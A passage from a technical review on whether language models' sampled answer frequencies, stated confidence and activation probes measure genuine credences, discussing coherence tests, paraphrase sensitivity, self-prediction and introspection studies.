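According to Matta and colleagues, research on self-consistency and semantic entropy usually relies on this assumption without stating it. Nobody can observe $c$ directly to compare it with the frequencies. But every value of $c$ comes from one probability distribution over worlds, so the values must obey the rules of probability. If the frequencies break those rules, they can't equal $c$.

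### Four tests

Matta and colleagues again used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, the reasoning model from their calibration test, with 16 responses per question at a temperature of 0.5. They took the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. For each rule, the table gives a made-up example and the actual result.

| Rule | Example | Result for answer frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in all possible answers adds up to 1 | Fincher, Coppola and everyone else who might have directed *Fight Club* | Always holds |
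| Confidence in a two-step answer is the product of the confidence in each step | 0.6 that Fincher directed it, times 0.8 that he then comes from Denver, gives 0.48 | Average gap of 0.257 |
| An easier question gets at least as much confidence as a harder one that implies it | "Where does Fincher come from?" and "Where does the director of *Fight Club* come from?" | Broken on 31% of questions |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the confidence | "Who directed *Fight Club*?" and "Which director made *Fight Club*?" | Average shift of 0.163 |

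The first result is trivial. Answer frequencies are shares of a whole, so they always add up to 1, just as the frequencies of die rolls do.

Verbalised confidence and P(True) can give incompatible answers probabilities that don't sum to 1, because the model assesses each answer separately. The total confidence in the different answers to a question differed from 1 by an average of 5.06 for verbalised confidence and 4.13 for P(True), so the model must often have been nearly certain of several incompatible answers. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) propose that models are suggestible about unfamiliar topics. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. They add that this may not be strictly irrational,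 because each prompt contains a different claim and the model could treat the claim's presence as evidence for it.

Verbalised confidence did better on the product rule, with an average gap of only 0.060. Matta and colleagues attribute this to the model nearly always stating a confidence close to 1, since 1 × 1 = 1. A constant score would also pass the implication and rewording tests. Although answer frequency broke the rules for credences, it was far better at separating right from wrong answers on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.825 compared with 0.559 for verbalised confidence and 0.596 for P(True).

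### What a violation could mean

A violation of a coherence rule shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the frequencies don't reflect its beliefs. Matta and colleagues propose attributing violations to the beliefs when a measure is stable under rewording but still breaks the other rules. Answer frequency isn't stable under rewording, so their criterion doesn't settle which explanation is right, yet they describe its violations as failures of the model.

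The implication test can also report a violation when a model's beliefs are coherent. Suppose a model is certain that Coppola directed *Fight Club* and that she comes from New York. When we ask where the film's director comes from, it answers "New York" in all 16 samples. We then ask where Fincher, the actual director, comes from, and it answers "Denver" in only eight of 16. The test counts this drop in confidence from 1 to 0.5 as a violation, but the model can consistently be sure where Coppola comes from and unsure where Fincher does.

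Matta and colleagues say that the structure of MuSiQue, their source of two-step questions, guarantees that answering the full question correctly entails answering the second step correctly. That is reasonable for someone who reaches the right answer by the intended route. The test, however, uses the model's most common answer, which may be wrong or may depend on a different first step. The product rule has a similar problem. A believer who is unsure of the director should add up the chances for every candidate $d$:

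$$P(\text{Denver}) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(\text{Denver} \mid d)$$

The product in the test is only one term of this sum. Both tests would be fairer if they used only questions whose first step the model gets right in nearly every sample.

Chance can produce violations too. If the true probability of the top answer is 0.7 for both the full question and the easier one, then with 16 samples each, the full question will have the higher frequency about 42% of the time. If the easier question's probability is 0.8 instead, this still happens about a fifth of the time. A rate of 31% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the violations are.

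Matta and colleagues also leave out refusals and responses that reach the length limit. Discarding refusals raises the frequency of the remaining answers, so if harder questions lead to more refusals, the model may look more certain on them than on easier ones.

Finally, a temperature of 0.5 can make coherent probabilities incoherent. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model asked for someone's home city gives Denver 0.4, one other American city 0.1 and five Canadian cities 0.1 each. Asked for the country, it gives the United States and Canada 0.5 each, which is consistent with its city probabilities. If each answer is a single token, sampling at 0.5 raises Denver to 0.73 but leaves the United States at 0.5, so the model seems more confident in the city than in the country that contains it. Matta and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, so some of their violations may have come from the temperature.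 Those violations would still be evidence against sampling faithfulness at 0.5, but not against the coherence of the model's beliefs.

### People are incoherent too

Human credences also break these rules. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to participants a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student. 85% of them judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. Few people would conclude from this that the participants had no degrees of belief about Linda.

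Matta and colleagues define $c$ as coherent, so their tests can only show that answer frequencies aren't *coherent* credences. Someone could reply that the model has incoherent credences and that sampling reveals them accurately. This reply preserves the belief interpretation, but then no pattern of frequencies, however inconsistent, could count against it. Anyone who defends the interpretation this way would need other evidence that the frequencies are credences at all.

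The probabilities that models state can also be incoherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for forecasts about events based on stock returns. They computed the largest guaranteed profit from betting against each set of forecasts, which would be zero if the forecasts were coherent. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had more logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. The size of the profit needs careful interpretation because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* points out, multiplying all the stakes multiplies any guaranteed profit. That paper therefore records only whether any set of bets guarantees a profit.

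Recent models do better on the rule that the Linda problem tests. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts on 50 English items, while Mistral Large did so 10% of the time. But all five models tested, including the three that never made this error, broke a different rule 28% to 33% of the time. That rule requires a probability to consistently rise or consistently fall as some quantity increases.

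### Rewording the question

A degree of belief that Fincher directed *Fight Club* shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent questions someone asks. Matta and colleagues found an average shift of 0.163 between rewordings, but they attribute it to sampling each prompt independently. Chance could account for much of it. If the true probability of an answer is 0.7 under both wordings, its frequency will differ by about 0.13 on average between two sets of 16 samples.

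Tests of nine other models gave stronger evidence, with average spreads across wordings ranging from 0.25 to 0.68. The paper's appendix lists 214 prompts for 35 facts, or about six wordings per fact. With that many wordings, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.29 between the highest and lowest frequencies if the true probability were always 0.7. Three of the nine models were near this level, but the other six had spreads of about 0.5 or more, which sampling noise can't easily explain. In the Llama 3 family, larger models were more sensitive to wording.

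The test may understate the problem, because it compares only the frequency of the top answer. If a model answers "Fincher" 80% of the time under one wording and "Coppola" 80% of the time under another, the measured shift is zero.

Other studies disagree about how serious this is. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that models may give very different answer distributions for prompts with the same meaning, and concludes that the uncertainty for one prompt may not represent uncertainty about its meaning. Dixon found that probabilities derived from a model's language were largely stable under paraphrase once he grouped phrases by meaning and calibrated them, though they still depended on the order of the evidence. In his medical example, a new wording moves probability between "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" but leaves their total at 0.60. Some apparent sensitivity to wording may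 therefore disappear once answers are grouped correctly.

*Mapping from Meaning* also found that sampling across several paraphrases improved calibration without reducing accuracy. One could define a model's credence as its average answer frequency across wordings, so that it wouldn't depend on any single wording. But the average could still change with the choice of wordings and their weights.

### Sampled and stated confidence

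Answer frequency, verbalised confidence and P(True) often disagree, even about which answer the model favours. They should roughly agree if they all measured one credence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B propose ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and then judge each answer separately. The answer the model was most likely to generate matched the one with the highest P(True) on only 592 of the questions.

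Studies also conflict over which measure predicts errors best. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares sampled and stated confidence in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The table shows AUROCs.

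| Study | Questions | Samples for answer frequency | Answer frequency | Verbalised confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matta and colleagues | SimpleQA | 16 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Del and colleagues | Maths | 8 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Del and colleagues | Science | 8 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Del and colleagues | Humanities | 8 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek | Trivia | 3 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Meyer and colleagues, Claude | Trivia | 3 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

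The comparison in Meyer and colleagues' study is rough, because each model made fewer than ten mistakes and three samples allow only four possible scores. But some of the mistakes would probably have gone undetected with more samples too, because all three extra samples matched the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

Del and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Matta and colleagues, since one of their models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is the same size and from the same family as the model Matta and colleagues used. How the model was asked for its confidence may matter. Del and colleagues told it to reflect on its certainty and give a number along with its answer, then averaged the numbers over the samples that agreed with the majority. Matta and colleagues asked for only a probability in a follow-up message. The questions also differed, since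 most of Del and colleagues' tasks were multiple-choice and SimpleQA is not.

Combining answer frequency with verbalised confidence worked better than using either alone. In maths, their average had an AUROC of 0.84 with only two samples, higher than either signal reached with eight. The gain could arise because the two signals are noisy measures of a single credence and averaging them reduces the noise, or because they measure separate quantities that each predict errors.

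In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a clearer problem with stated confidence. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and as a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlations between these were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering of the questions.

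The decision to answer or pass works like a bet. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is $p - 2(1 - p)$, so answering is better than passing when $p$ is above two-thirds. The models stated a confidence of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but they then passed in 27% of those cases. If the stated number was a credence, it often had little influence on the choice.

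Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on the 842 test questions for which they had every signal. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error (0.033 compared with 0.068), largely because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. Agreement had about twice the resolution, a measure of how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities instead of repeated answers. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the average confidence implied by token probabilities on the same items.

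These disagreements mean the measures can't all be accurate readings of one credence, but they might describe different states. When a model states its confidence after a chain of thought, the number can depend on that chain, whereas answer frequency averages over many chains. A model could therefore state 95% confidence after each chain and still reach the same answer in only 60% of them.

### Adding information

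Credences should also change when the believer learns something. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested whether the spread of a model's answers falls as it gets more of the relevant text. In multiple imputation, an analyst fills in missing data several times, and the variation among the completed versions shows how much uncertainty the missing data cause. Van Buuren treats repeated answers to a question with missing context in the same way.

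The study used 400 questions from SQuAD, each with a paragraph that contains the answer. It gave GPT-4o-mini none of the paragraph, the beginning of it, or all of it, and sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. When asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50 without the paragraph, the model gave answers that included "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions". With the full paragraph, it consistently answered "Golden anniversary".

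If $H_0$ is the entropy without context and $H(C)$ the entropy with context $C$, the share of the original uncertainty that the context resolves is

$$\rho = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H(C))}{H_0}.$$

The full paragraph resolved about 80% of the entropy, and longer excerpts resolved more than shorter ones. The formula counts any increase in entropy as zero, so the 80% figure can't reflect cases where context made the answers more varied. Van Buuren grouped answers by exact wording rather than meaning, but limited them to three words, which should reduce the effect of phrasing.

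The frequency of the top answer responded less. Van Buuren examined 148 questions on which the paragraph made a large difference to both accuracy and entropy. Without the paragraph, the model was right only 5% of the time, but its top answer still had an average frequency of 0.52. That is far too high as an estimate of accuracy, but it could still match the model's credence if the model was overconfident.

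On 41 of the 400 questions, the model gave the same wrong answer every time without the paragraph and the right answer with it. For example, it took "AFC" to mean the Asian Football Confederation, when the paragraph was about the American Football Conference. Van Buuren calls such cases biased, but this answer is reasonable for someone who has seen only the abbreviation. Removing the paragraph changed the evidence for the answer and also the most natural reading of the question.

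We should expect a coherent believer's entropy to fall on average as she learns more, though it can rise in a particular case. However, a program with no beliefs could produce the same fall by copying the answer when it appears in the text and guessing at random when it doesn't.

Conflicting or irrelevant documents are a harder test. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) propose five rules for how a model's uncertainty should respond in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and adds them to the prompt. Suppose a model says that Manchester United play at Old Trafford, both before and after seeing a document. Its uncertainty should fall if the document supports the answer and stay about the same if the document is irrelevant. If the model keeps saying "Wembley" despite a document that contradicts it, its uncertainty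 should rise. Soudani and colleagues found that existing measures, including semantic entropy, satisfied only two of the five rules and broke the other three in most cases.

Two of the rules require more than coherence. Under one of them, if a trustworthy document changes a model's answer from wrong to right, the model must be less uncertain about the new answer than it was about the old one. A fan who was certain the ground was Wembley and then reads that it is Old Trafford may change her mind and still be less sure than before. That would break the rule, even though it is a coherent response to surprising evidence.

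## Can a model predict its own answer distribution without sampling?

A person who is 60% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* can usually tell us so without answering the question a hundred times and counting the answers. For a language model, we have needed at least ten samples to get even a rough estimate of its answer distribution. If the model could give us the distribution directly, the estimate would take less compute, and the distribution would look a little more like a set of beliefs that the model can consult.

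"The model knows its own distribution" could mean several things, which researchers test in different ways. The activations in the table are the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The model can state its distribution when asked | Compare the statement with many samples |
| The model can learn to give its distribution | Train it on its own samples, then try new questions |
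| The model's activations carry information about the distribution | Train a simple classifier on the activations |
| Another network can predict the distribution | Train a separate network to forecast the answers |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A woman's body carries information about her blood pressure, and a doctor can measure it, but she probably can't tell us what it is.

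### Scoring a model's description of its answers

In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can describe their answer distributions in words. If a model usually answers Paris when asked for the main city of France, a good description might give Paris 75% and mention Toulouse and Marseille as alternatives.

To score such a description, we have to compare one piece of text with a distribution over many. Kirchhof and colleagues reason that a perfect summary would be exactly as useful as the samples themselves for predicting the model's next answer. If $A$ is a set of sampled answers, $S$ the summary and $B$ a further answer from the same model, the condition is

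$$I(S;B) = I(A;B),$$

where $I$ is again mutual information.

Their metric, also called SelfReflect, tests this with a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Suppose the further answer is "The first Australian prime minister was Edmund Barton". A program hides the word "Barton" and asks a second language model, the judge, to supply it. The judge does this twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The score is the average distance between the judge's two sets of probabilities:

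$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\Big[W_1\big(p_J(B_i \mid S, B_{-i}),\; p_J(B_i \mid A, B_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $B_i$ is the hidden word, $B_{-i}$ is the rest of the answer and $p_J$ is the judge's probability distribution. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability we would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the judge gives Barton 0.7 and Deakin 0.3 after the summary, but 0.8 and 0.2 after the samples. If we treat any two different words as a distance of 1 apart, $W_1$ is 0.1.

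The benchmark uses 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, the program takes 50 further answers and hides each word in turn, except very common ones. Lower scores are better, and Kirchhof and colleagues multiply them by 1,000 for readability.

The SelfReflect paper tests its metric on summaries of known quality. Some were good, and others were "almost good", meaning they were faithful but left out some possibilities or details. SelfReflect ranked the good summary higher in 93% of pairs, while a language model that rated the summaries directly did so in only 47%. The metric also agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

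However, a poor SelfReflect score can come from missing details as well as wrong probabilities for the semantic classes. If the sampled answers mention that Barton took office in 1901, a summary that leaves out the year will score worse, even if it gives Barton the right probability.

### Asking for the distribution

Kirchhof and colleagues compared a single answer, produced by greedy decoding, with three kinds of summary. For the summaries, they asked the model to summarise all the possible answers either immediately, after a chain of thought, or after reading ten of its own samples. The table shows some of the results.

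| Model | Ordinary answer | Summary | Chain of thought, then summary | Ten samples, then summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96 | 102 | 105 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

Across 16 post-trained models, asking for a summary never improved the score by more than one point over an ordinary answer. Chain of thought improved the score by two points in three small models and worsened it in the other 13. Four reasoning models did no better. In QwQ 32B, for example, the score worsened from 96 for an ordinary answer to 105 for a summary after reasoning.

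An ordinary answer is hard to improve on as a summary of a model's answers because these models often give only one. Qwen2.5 32B gave the same answer in every sample on 49% of the questions, and for those questions that answer alone is the best possible summary. Asking the model for all the possibilities can then lead it to add answers it would never otherwise give.

Qwen2.5 72B's samples agreed on 54% of the questions, but on 67% of these its chain-of-thought summary still contained several answers. When the samples disagreed, the summary contained several answers 85% of the time. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the actual spread of the samples, though the gap between 67% and 85% suggests that they carry a little information about it.

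Giving the model ten of its own samples improved the score for 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions were the two smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. People who read samples from Qwen2.5 72B and summarised them scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions. So the larger models can describe a distribution well when they are given samples from it. But this isn't self-knowledge in any interesting sense, because the people did about as well without access to the model's weights.

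One possible explanation for the poor scores without samples is that the model took the request to cover any answer someone might reasonably give. A person asked to list every possible director of *Fight Club* might include a few she would never name if asked who directed it. Kirchhof and colleagues tried to find the best prompts, so bad wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A model's summary might reflect its credences even when its samples don't. The quiz contestant from earlier is 60% sure of Fincher but gives his name every time. If we asked her for a summary, she might say that it is probably Fincher but could be Coppola. SelfReflect would penalise this honest report, because all 50 of her sampled answers would be Fincher. Post-training can make a model behave like the contestant, and all 16 models had been through it. Kirchhof and colleagues sometimes call the answer distribution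 the model's "internal belief distribution", but they explain in a footnote that they mean the answers it could give if sampled repeatedly. Their results show that models describe this distribution badly, but that would mean they also describe their beliefs badly only if the distribution and the beliefs were the same thing.

### Training a model on its own samples

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether a model that can't state its distribution when asked could learn to do so. They took 10,000 summaries that Qwen3 8B had written after reading its own samples, and trained the model to produce such summaries from the question alone. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones, even those from the same set. The model had apparently memorised individual summaries without learning a general way to predict its answers.

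Nakkiran and colleagues had more success with an easier task. They asked whether base models can predict their own answer distributions, because their theory implies that models that can do this will be calibrated. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is the product of two narrow matrices, and its rank is their shared narrow dimension, here 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 17 million in the full matrix. If such a small addition is enough, the model presumably already had most of the necessary information.

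The researchers sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K maths problem and extracted the final answers, without marking which were correct. They then trained the adapter to give these answers directly after the question. If 30 of the 50 responses to a problem ended in 72 and the other 20 in 70, the training data paired the question with 72 thirty times and with 70 twenty times, so the training loss was lowest when the adapter gave the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

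On 2,000 problems that they had kept out of training, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's answer distribution $\pi_x$ and the adapter's prediction $p_\phi$. This is the adapter's average loss minus the semantic entropy:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_x}\big[-\ln p_\phi(b \mid x)\big] - H(\pi_x)$$

In the example, the semantic entropy is 0.673 nats. An adapter that gave both answers a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693, so the gap would be 0.020. A perfect prediction would have a gap of zero.

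Nakkiran and colleagues did this for five Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three response styles (a short phrase, a full sentence and a chain of thought). In these 15 cases, a small gap tended to go with a small calibration error, as the theory predicts. The cases where both were large were the five with a chain of thought and the one where the smallest model answered in full sentences.

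This is a fairly weak test of the theory because all the models came from one family, all the problems came from one set, and chain of thought accounts for most of the poor results. Chain of thought could harm calibration for some other reason and also make answers hard to predict, which would produce the same pattern. Sampling may also exaggerate the pattern. If the researchers computed semantic entropy directly from the answer frequencies in 50 samples, their estimate will be too low on average, which makes the gap too large. With 11 equally likely answers, the error is about 0.1 nats, and it grows with the number of answers.

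The good results for short phrases are also easy to overinterpret. A base model that answers in a phrase already gives each phrase its probability in the answer distribution, so the adapter can do well by changing almost nothing. Full sentences require a little more, since the adapter has to predict the answer before the model has settled on the wording. Only the chain-of-thought setting requires it to predict the outcome of a long process before that process starts, and it did badly there.

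Even a perfect adapter wouldn't state the distribution the way Kirchhof and colleagues asked for. It would give 72 in 60% of its responses, and we would have to read its token probabilities or sample it repeatedly to find the 60%. It could be unable to state that percentage in a sentence.

### Predicting whether it will know

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, before anyone had proposed an answer. The researchers called this probability P(IK), for "I know". To get training data, they sampled the model's answers to many questions and marked them right or wrong. The models predicted P(IK) well on the kinds of question they had trained on, but generalised only partly to other tasks, where their predictions were also less well calibrated. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint.

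P(IK) estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly, not how its answers are distributed. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia should have a P(IK) of 0 for that question, although the frequency of its top answer is 1. Training a model to predict P(IK) also requires someone to mark the answers, whereas training the adapter requires only the model's own samples.

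In the same study, models were better at judging whether a particular answer was true if they had first seen several of their own samples. This resembles the SelfReflect result and has the same limitation, since any reader could use the samples as evidence.

### Reading uncertainty from the activations

If a model can't report its semantic entropy, we might still be able to read it from the activations. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained classifiers to do this. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. Theirs are linear, so each one multiplies the activations $h$ at one layer and one token by a set of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a probability:

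$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To get the training data, they sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and computed the discrete semantic entropy. They then split the questions into a low group and a high group, choosing the cut-off that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible. If five questions had entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.3, the cut-off would fall between 0.3 and 1.0. As with the adapter, nobody had to mark answers as right or wrong.

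Once trained, the probe needs no sampling and adds almost no computation to generating a single answer. Kossen and colleagues tried activations from the end of the answer and from the last token of the question, before the model had produced anything. They report that both carried information about semantic entropy, across several models and many layers.

The weights and the question together fix the answer distribution, so the network must contain the information in some form. The probe results show that a weighted sum of the activations at a single token is enough to recover part of it, which was not guaranteed.

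A network may encode this information without using it in its answers. Brzezinka's Polish models hardly ever refused questions about invented names, although their activations for these names differed from those for famous ones. A probe could likewise find a pattern in the activations that doesn't affect what the model writes about its own confidence.

The pattern might also reflect the question rather than the model. Activations encode the topic, so a probe could learn that questions about obscure footballers tend to get varied answers. An experienced quiz-setter could predict this without looking inside any network. To check, one could train a second probe on a different model's activations to predict the first model's entropy. If the second probe did just as well, both would probably be relying on how hard the questions are for language models in general.

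### A separate network that forecasts answers

A semantic entropy probe predicts only whether the entropy is high or low, not which answers the model will give. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to predict those answers. Distillation normally means training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Here the student has between 600,000 and 10 million parameters, and the teacher is a language model with 3 to 8 billion.

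The student receives the language model's activations at the last token of the question. An embedding model turns each sampled answer into a point in space, and the student predicts where the points will fall. Its prediction is a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped clouds:

$$f(z \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_k(h), \sigma_k^2(h)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a point in the space of answers and $h$ is the activations. The student computes the weight $\pi_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and width $\sigma_k$ of each cloud from $h$. For a question about Australia's capital, it might place a large cloud near the answers that mean Canberra and a smaller one near those that mean Sydney.

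Phillips and colleagues measure the spread of this forecast with the Rényi entropy of order 2, which has an exact formula for such mixtures:

$$H_2 = -\ln \int f(z \mid h)^2\, dz$$

For separate classes, the integral becomes the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent answers agree. If the probabilities are 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne, this chance is 0.46 and the entropy, its negative logarithm, is 0.78 nats.

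They trained a student for each of seven language models on 4,000 questions, with 32 sampled answers per question, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table shows each method's AUROC for predicting wrong answers, averaged over the seven models. The MMLU questions are academic questions that make sense without their multiple-choice options.

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | Work for each new question |
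| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.66 | 32 answers, plus comparisons |
| Spread of the sampled answers' embeddings | 0.70 | 0.65 | 32 answers |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.76 | 0.63 | One forward pass |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.77 | 0.68 | One forward pass |
| Semantic self-distillation | 0.71 | 0.62 | One forward pass |

Semantic entropy did best on trivia, but the semantic entropy probe scored less than 0.05 lower without any sampling. The probe trained on marked answers did slightly better than the semantic entropy probe, though Kossen and colleagues found that such probes generalise less well to new tasks. The student did worst on MMLU and second worst on TriviaQA.

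The figures in the table leave out training. Before a student can be used, the language model has to produce 128,000 answers to other questions to train it. Sampling 32 answers per question would take 4,000 questions to reach that number, so the student reduces the total amount of sampling only if it is used on more than 4,000 questions.

On TriviaQA, the student predicted errors slightly better than the spread of the samples it was trained on. Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the student smooths over similar questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the measured spread is zero. The student may still predict a wide spread, because the model gave varied answers to similar questions in training. That prediction is useful as a warning of error, but it is wrong about the model's answer distribution. A better AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the student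 predicts the answer distribution more accurately.

The student could tell the model's own answer to a question from an answer to an unrelated question, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99. This is easy because an unrelated answer can be obviously wrong, such as a painter's name for a question about a capital city. When the student had to choose among the four original options for MMLU questions, it picked the right one 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models got 36% to 55% right without seeing the options.

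The student seems to predict the kind of answer well, but the specific answer much less precisely. The multiple-choice test isn't ideal for showing this because it scores the student on choosing the correct option. If the language model most often gives a wrong answer, a student that predicted it perfectly would choose that answer and lose the point. A fairer test would measure how often the student's top choice matches the language model's most frequent answer.

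Students also track the spread of the samples more faithfully for some models than for others. Phillips and colleagues found that students that tracked it poorly also predicted errors poorly, and they recommend checking how well a student tracks the spread before relying on it. They suspect that one token's activations at one layer may hold too little information, and giving the student more of the activations helped modestly for some models. A student's failure therefore wouldn't show that the information is missing from the whole network.

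### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

A woman can probably predict what she will order at her favourite restaurant, but so can her husband, who has watched her order for years. To show that she has special insight into her own choices, which philosophers call privileged access, she would have to predict them better than someone who has seen all the same evidence.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model on records of its own behaviour to predict properties of its responses in hypothetical situations, such as whether its response to a prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on the same records to predict the first model's behaviour. If the records were the only source of information, the second model should have predicted the first model's behaviour about as well as the first model did, or better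 if it was more capable overall.

In tests with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the model predicting itself did better. Its predictions about itself remained accurate even after the researchers changed its behaviour through further training. They take this as evidence of introspection, but the method worked only on simple tasks similar enough to the training examples.

A model could pass this test by simulating its own behaviour. Asked for the second letter of the answer it would give to some question, it could work out the answer within the forward pass and then report the letter. Other models lack this advantage because they don't have the same weights. This method would predict the model's answer without requiring any separate information about how likely it was to give a different one. To predict its answer distribution this way, the model would have to work out many answers, or else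 use the probabilities of the one token that determines the answer.

Song, Hu and Mahowald reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's token probabilities give an independent measure of what it has learned. For example, one can ask a model which of two sentences is grammatical, then check which one it gives the higher probability. They found no evidence that a model's replies matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model.

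The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. The comparison with a very similar model is also a hard test, because when two models have nearly the same probabilities, neither can show much of an advantage.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model must have an advantage over outside observers to count as introspecting. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* argues that a model which correctly works out its sampling temperature from the text it has just written could count as introspecting in a minimal sense. Song, Lederman and colleagues reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that anyone could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. They propose that a process is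 introspective only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

By this standard, a model that summarises its own samples isn't introspecting, because another model could summarise them just as easily. The adapter experiment doesn't show whether the models introspect, because Nakkiran and colleagues trained each adapter to predict the model it was attached to. An adapter on a different model might have predicted the same answers equally well.

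We could settle this by taking two models of similar ability and training two adapters for each, one to predict its own answers and one to predict the other model's. If each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, greater general ability couldn't explain both results. The answers would have to follow a chain of thought. When a model answers directly with a phrase, its own adapter starts out with nearly the right distribution because it is attached to the model that produced the answers.

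## What would justify inferring a credence from a frequency?

Even if a model predicted its own answer frequencies perfectly, this might show only that it can predict what it will write. If it answers "Fincher" in 60% of trials, we need a further premise to infer that it has a credence of 0.6 that Fincher is the correct answer. Keeling and Street argue that nobody has given a good reason to accept such a premise.

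### Are there any credences to measure?

Keeling and Street conclude that when researchers write that a model is 95% confident, they generally mean it literally and have in mind the same kind of mental state that people have. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about film directors as well as in claims about which token comes next, so the phrase doesn't seem to be shorthand for next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street also argue that many researchers want more than a useful number, because they are trying to build honest models, and a model is honest about its confidence only if it states the confidence it has. Researchers also treat it as a problem that a model might produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person, which wouldn't matter to someone who wanted only calibrated numbers.

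It is less clear whether models have such states. If a state is a credence because of its role in a computation, then computers could have credences, just as brains can. One argument that models have credences is an inference to the best explanation. Suppose a model finds its way around a simulated building with text commands such as "move left", and then describes the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout might explain how it did this, but so might statistical patterns in language.

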